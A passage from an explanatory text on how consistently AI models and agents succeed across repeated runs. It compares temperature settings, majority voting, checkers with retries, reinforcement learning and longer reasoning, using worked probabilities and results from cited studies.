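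AgentLens's scenarios are examples of recurring work. Podivilov and colleagues interviewed programmers about what they had done that day or the day before, and gave more weight to recent activities. Such work rarely repeats exactly, since the code has changed and the programmer words the request differently. Rabanser and colleagues tested the effect of wording separately, using five paraphrases of each task. Sensitivity to wording varied widely between models, and the latest models generally showed modest improvements. Trials that repeat a task exactly leave out changes in code and wording, so they will usually understate how much results differ in practice.

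Repeated runs are useful to developers even when no user repeats a task, because they show which failures are due to chance. In AgentLens, one point failed in all five runs, and five others passed in only two. These could look the same after a single run, but the point that always failed needs a fix to the agent or the test, while the others might pass on a retry.

Which of two agents appears better can also depend on chance. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, the coding agent Codex, running on Luna, solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in three passes. An agent that queried a database solved between 66% and 71%. A researcher who ran each agent only once could have found either one better.

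## What makes a correct result repeat

A system gives the right result every time only if p, its chance of success on each trial, is close to 1. Developers can raise p by changing how the system samples, compares or checks its outputs, or by training the model further. A lower temperature or a majority vote makes common answers more common, even when they are wrong. Retries need a checker that recognises failures. Training and longer reasoning help much more on some tasks than on others.

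### Lower temperature

Lowering the temperature helps only if the right answer is already the more likely one. When a model answers with one of two words, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.941, but reduces it from 0.4 to 0.308.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) uses "temperature profile" to mean a question's success probability as a function of temperature. The profile is harder to predict for long responses, because temperature acts on each token and not on the final answer. Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways. The first has a probability of 40% and always leads to the wrong answer, while the other two have 30% each and always lead to the right one. The success probability is 60% at temperature 1 and 53% at 0.5. At 0 the model always fails, because it always begins in the first way, which is the most likely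 of the three even though the other two are more likely combined.

Across a benchmark, a lower temperature can make results much more consistent without making them more accurate. In the earlier example of true-or-false questions, p is uniformly distributed at temperature 1 and either 0 or 1 at temperature 0. The average success rate is 50% in both cases, but the lower temperature raises pass^5 from 17% to 50% and reduces pass@5 from 83% to 50%. A developer with a good checker may therefore prefer the higher temperature.

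Measurements mostly show that models give more consistent outputs at lower temperatures. *LLM4Trust* (2026) tested models on trust evaluation, running each one five times at each temperature. Fewer samples received differing outputs at lower temperatures, but accuracy had no clear relation to temperature. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) compared temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 over three runs. Accuracy was slightly lower at the higher temperatures. Consistency hardly changed for the GPT models but fell more noticeably for the Claude models and Mistral Large.

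The consistency of small models seems to depend more on the temperature setting. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) measures consistency by the share of multiple-choice questions it classes as "SURE". For nine small models, this share averaged 69% at a temperature of 0.3, 46% at 0.7 and 32% at 1.0. The medium-sized models in the same tests had shares in the upper 90s.

Further training may also make a model less sensitive to temperature. In *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), the accuracy of two models trained to follow instructions, Mixtral and Qwen, stayed steady from run to run even at temperature 1.0. OLMoE-7B, a base model without that training, became less accurate and less predictable as the temperature rose. But consistency here refers to how much a model's total score varied between runs, not how often its individual answers changed.

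Some reasoning models don't let the user set the temperature, and an attempt to set it can fail unnoticed. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, requested temperature 0 on every call. OpenAI's own interface rejects that request for its reasoning models, but the paper's calls raised no error, and the model sampled at its internal default temperature. Two responses reached the same correct value through derivations that differed token by token.

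### Majority vote

A vote compares final answers, so it can combine different routes to the same one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method in three steps:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample several responses to the same question.
3. Discard the reasoning and return the most common final answer.

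If the model gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer, a vote of five succeeds when at least three responses are right:

$$V(p) = \sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^j(1-p)^{5-j}$$

Taking the majority of five answers turns p = 0.8 into 0.942 and p = 0.4 into 0.317, almost the same as halving the temperature on the two-word question. The two methods differ when several routes lead to the right answer. In the example with three ways to begin, a majority vote over five answers at temperature 1 raises p from 0.60 to 0.68, whereas lowering the temperature reduces it.

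Voting can improve repeatability much more than accuracy. On two tasks with success rates of 80% and 40%, a majority vote over five responses raises the average success rate only from 60% to 63%. But the chance that five separate requests for the first task all succeed rises from 33% to 74%, which raises the average pass^5 across both tasks from 17% to 37%. With voting, five requests for a task require 25 responses instead of five.

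A vote can help even when p is below one half, provided the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30% and seven wrong answers have 10% each. Five votes, with ties broken at random, pick the right answer 43% of the time, and with enough votes it will almost always win. If all the wrong responses gave the same answer, five votes would pick the right one only 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a single response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the point about scattered answers, but it also states that accuracy always improves with more votes, which is false for any question whose most common answer is wrong.

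In the textbook's example of a large gain, voting over 40 responses raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, from 56.5% to 74.4% on primary-school word problems. The guide puts the point of diminishing returns at about 40 responses. Agents seem to gain much less from voting. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The agents could search for documents, read them and submit an answer. Voting over three runs added 2.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and less than one point for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

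Mehta's explanation is that agents' errors are systematic. An early wrong action can lead the agent to the same wrong answer run after run, and voting can't correct an error that keeps repeating. He found that 61% of Claude's errors came on questions where its actions were consistent, compared with 25% of Llama's, which fits Llama's larger gain from voting. But he contrasts these gains with gains of 5 to 17 points for single responses, which may come from many more than three votes, so some of the difference could disappear if the number of votes were equal.

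Disagreement was more useful as a warning. When an agent answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose to between 87% and 88% for every model except Gemini. Multiplying these accuracies by the share of questions answered gives the results as percentages of all questions:

| Model | Right, one run | Wrong, one run | Right, if all three agree | Wrong, if all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
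| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 18.5% | 54.3% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 20.4% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 26.4% | 46.9% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 27.8% | 47.5% | 17.2% |

The rule removed most of the wrong answers from the first three models, but also about a third or more of the right ones. This is worthwhile only if a person can take over the unanswered questions. For Gemini, the rule removed wrong answers at nearly the same rate as right ones.

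Asking a model how confident it is identifies wrong answers less well than checking whether its runs disagree. Mehta had three of the models rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run. When a question the model got wrong was paired with one it got right, disagreement between runs identified the wrong one 65% to 74% of the time. The confidence ratings did so 48% to 55% of the time, which is about as good as guessing.

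Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, and two correct essays or code changes rarely match. An agent that runs five times may book five flights before the vote, so each run has to propose actions instead of taking them, or work on a separate copy of the data.

### Checking and trying again

A system with a checker can discard failed attempts. It makes up to r attempts and stops at the first one the checker accepts. If the checker never makes a mistake, the chance of success is the task's pass@r, or 1 − (1 − p)^r.

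Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability w. A single attempt is right and accepted with probability p, or wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)w. The checker rejects it with the remaining probability, q = (1 − p)(1 − w). The system reaches its second attempt with probability q, its third with probability q², and so on, which gives

$$P(\text{success}) = p\,(1+q+\dots+q^{r-1}) = p\,\frac{1-q^r}{1-q}$$

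The formula for the chance of ending with a wrong answer is the same, except that (1 − p)w replaces the first p. The table uses p = 0.4 and a checker that accepts one wrong answer in ten.

| Attempts allowed | Success, perfect checker | Success, imperfect checker | Wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 61.6% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.3% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 86.8% | 13.0% |
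| No limit | 100% | 87.0% | 13.0% |

With the imperfect checker, success levels off at p/(p + (1 − p)w), and each extra attempt is another chance to accept a wrong answer. Reaching 99% with unlimited attempts requires a checker that accepts at most 0.7% of wrong answers when p = 0.4, or 4% when p = 0.8, so a weaker model needs a better checker.

The value of w also varies between tasks. If a model keeps making the same mistake and the automated tests don't cover it, w is close to 1 on that task, and the system returns the wrong answer as often as it would without a checker. A language model that checks its own work may have the same gap in knowledge that caused the error.

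Checking parts of a task separately can save attempts. If a task has two parts, each with a 50% chance of success, and a perfect checker, three attempts at the whole task give a 58% chance of completing it. Three attempts at each part give a 77% chance, for no more work. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) studies this approach and derives how many errors the accepted intermediate results can contain while the whole task still reaches a target reliability within a limited number of attempts. This limit is strict for long tasks. For ten steps to all be right with 99% probability, each must be right with about 99.9% probability. The paper also notes that a correct intermediate answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning.

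Running a model as an agent doesn't guarantee repeatable success either. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared single-pass code generation with two agent harnesses on 17 engineering simulation tasks, with five trials each. The simpler harness raised pass@3 for all six models but pass^3 for only four, though with so few tasks the two exceptions could be due to chance. Most of the gains came on tasks that the models had already solved in some trials. The highest pass^3 was 78.8%, from Claude Opus 5 in the other harness, OpenHands.

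Some failures come from a tool instead of the model. Gupta's ReliabilityBench separates tool faults that a retry can overcome, such as a brief timeout, from those it can't, such as a suspended account. An agent with a simple loop of reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). One that also reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67%) and made more extra tool calls per fault. Gupta suggests simpler retry logic is better, but a difference this size could easily arise by chance.

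Retries are unsafe when an action can't be undone, as with the wrongly cancelled order earlier. Timeouts are particularly risky. If the connection fails during a payment, the bank may already have made it, and a retry would pay twice. One common safeguard is to attach a unique identifier to each payment so that the bank ignores duplicates. Another is to check the proposed payment before sending it. In the example above, an agent that checks up to three proposals would carry out a wrong action 11% of the time, compared with 60% if it acted on its first proposal without a check.

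### Reinforcement learning and pass@k

Training can raise p, so users need fewer attempts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes solutions to problems with known answers. A program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training then makes rewarded solutions more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model to solve new problems or mainly makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

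Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for the second view. They compared models before and after such training on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models had a higher pass@1, but the original models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On a set of competition problems, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead but eventually fell behind.

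Suppose, for example, that training raises p from 0.3 to 0.9 on one problem but lowers it from 0.02 to 0 on another.

| Measure, averaged over both problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 16% | 45% |
| pass^5 | 0.1% | 30% |
| pass@5 | 46% | 50% |
| pass@128 | 96% | 50% |

This training greatly helps a user who needs the same task done correctly every time, even though the model can now solve only one of the problems. The loss matters to someone who has a checker and can run dozens of attempts, and to researchers who hope training will produce new methods.

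Pass@k can reward lucky guesses when k is large. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. For 25 primary-school problems, the original model had at least one sound solution to 24 and the trained model to 23. For six AIME problems, the counts were five and four. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the original models' lead, although these samples are small.

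They also found that the original models already assigned substantial probability to the trained models' solutions, which supports the view that training selects among existing solutions. It is harder to show that a trained model has lost the ability to solve a problem. At p = 0.001, a model will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so a problem it rarely solves can look like one it cannot solve.

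*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for curriculum training, which presents problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. The order could plausibly matter because it affects how often the model earns a reward. If p is 0.001 and the model writes eight solutions, the chance that any of them earns a reward is 0.8%, so the model has almost nothing to learn from. If practice on easier problems first raises p to 0.1, that chance becomes 57%. A curriculum could then make hard problems routinely solvable, though a sceptic might reply that the model could already solve them occasionally, since p was never zero.

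The strongest evidence that training adds new ability would be a trained model whose pass@k stays above the original's even at very large k. Yue and colleagues did not find this in any of the model families they tested. But their models are small by current standards, and they suggest that longer training, or training in which the model interacts with an environment over many turns, could produce a different result. Milletarì and Kundu's comparison on business tasks doesn't show whether training adds new ability, because 20 attempts may be too few for the original model to overtake the trained one.

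Learning from another model's solutions, called distillation, is different because the student sees solutions it might never have produced. Yue and colleagues report that distillation can extend the range of problems a model solves. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found both more frequent success and a wider range of solvable tasks in agents that learned command-line work from a teacher's recorded runs. With the shortest training horizon, the agent solved 24 tasks at least once, but it solved 15 of those in only one or two of eight attempts. Tripling the horizon mostly made these occasional successes more frequent. Some other tasks became solvable only with longer horizons, because they took 20 to 33 rounds of trial and adjustment, which short training examples rarely included.

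### More reasoning

A model can also raise p by writing out more reasoning before it answers, which gives it a chance to find and fix mistakes. This works only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. Suppose a review corrects half of all wrong drafts but ruins 2% of right ones. It would raise p from 0.4 to 0.69 on a hard task and from 0.8 to 0.88 on an easier one, but lower it from 0.99 to 0.975 on a very easy one.

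The benefit also depends on the kind of task. Kelly and colleagues found a smaller benefit for visual questions. One likely reason is that a model can recheck a sum from the text in front of it, but more text doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture.

More effort doesn't always give better results, even within one model. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 12 tasks at low, medium and high effort, and its scores did not rise steadily with effort. Some of the irregularity is probably noise, because most combinations of task and effort level had only three runs.

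The benchmark's main runs all used high effort, but results still varied from run to run. On tasks in high-energy physics, six of the eight models had similar best-of-three scores, averaging between 0.63 and 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average scores differed mainly because some models failed more often on tasks they could all do.
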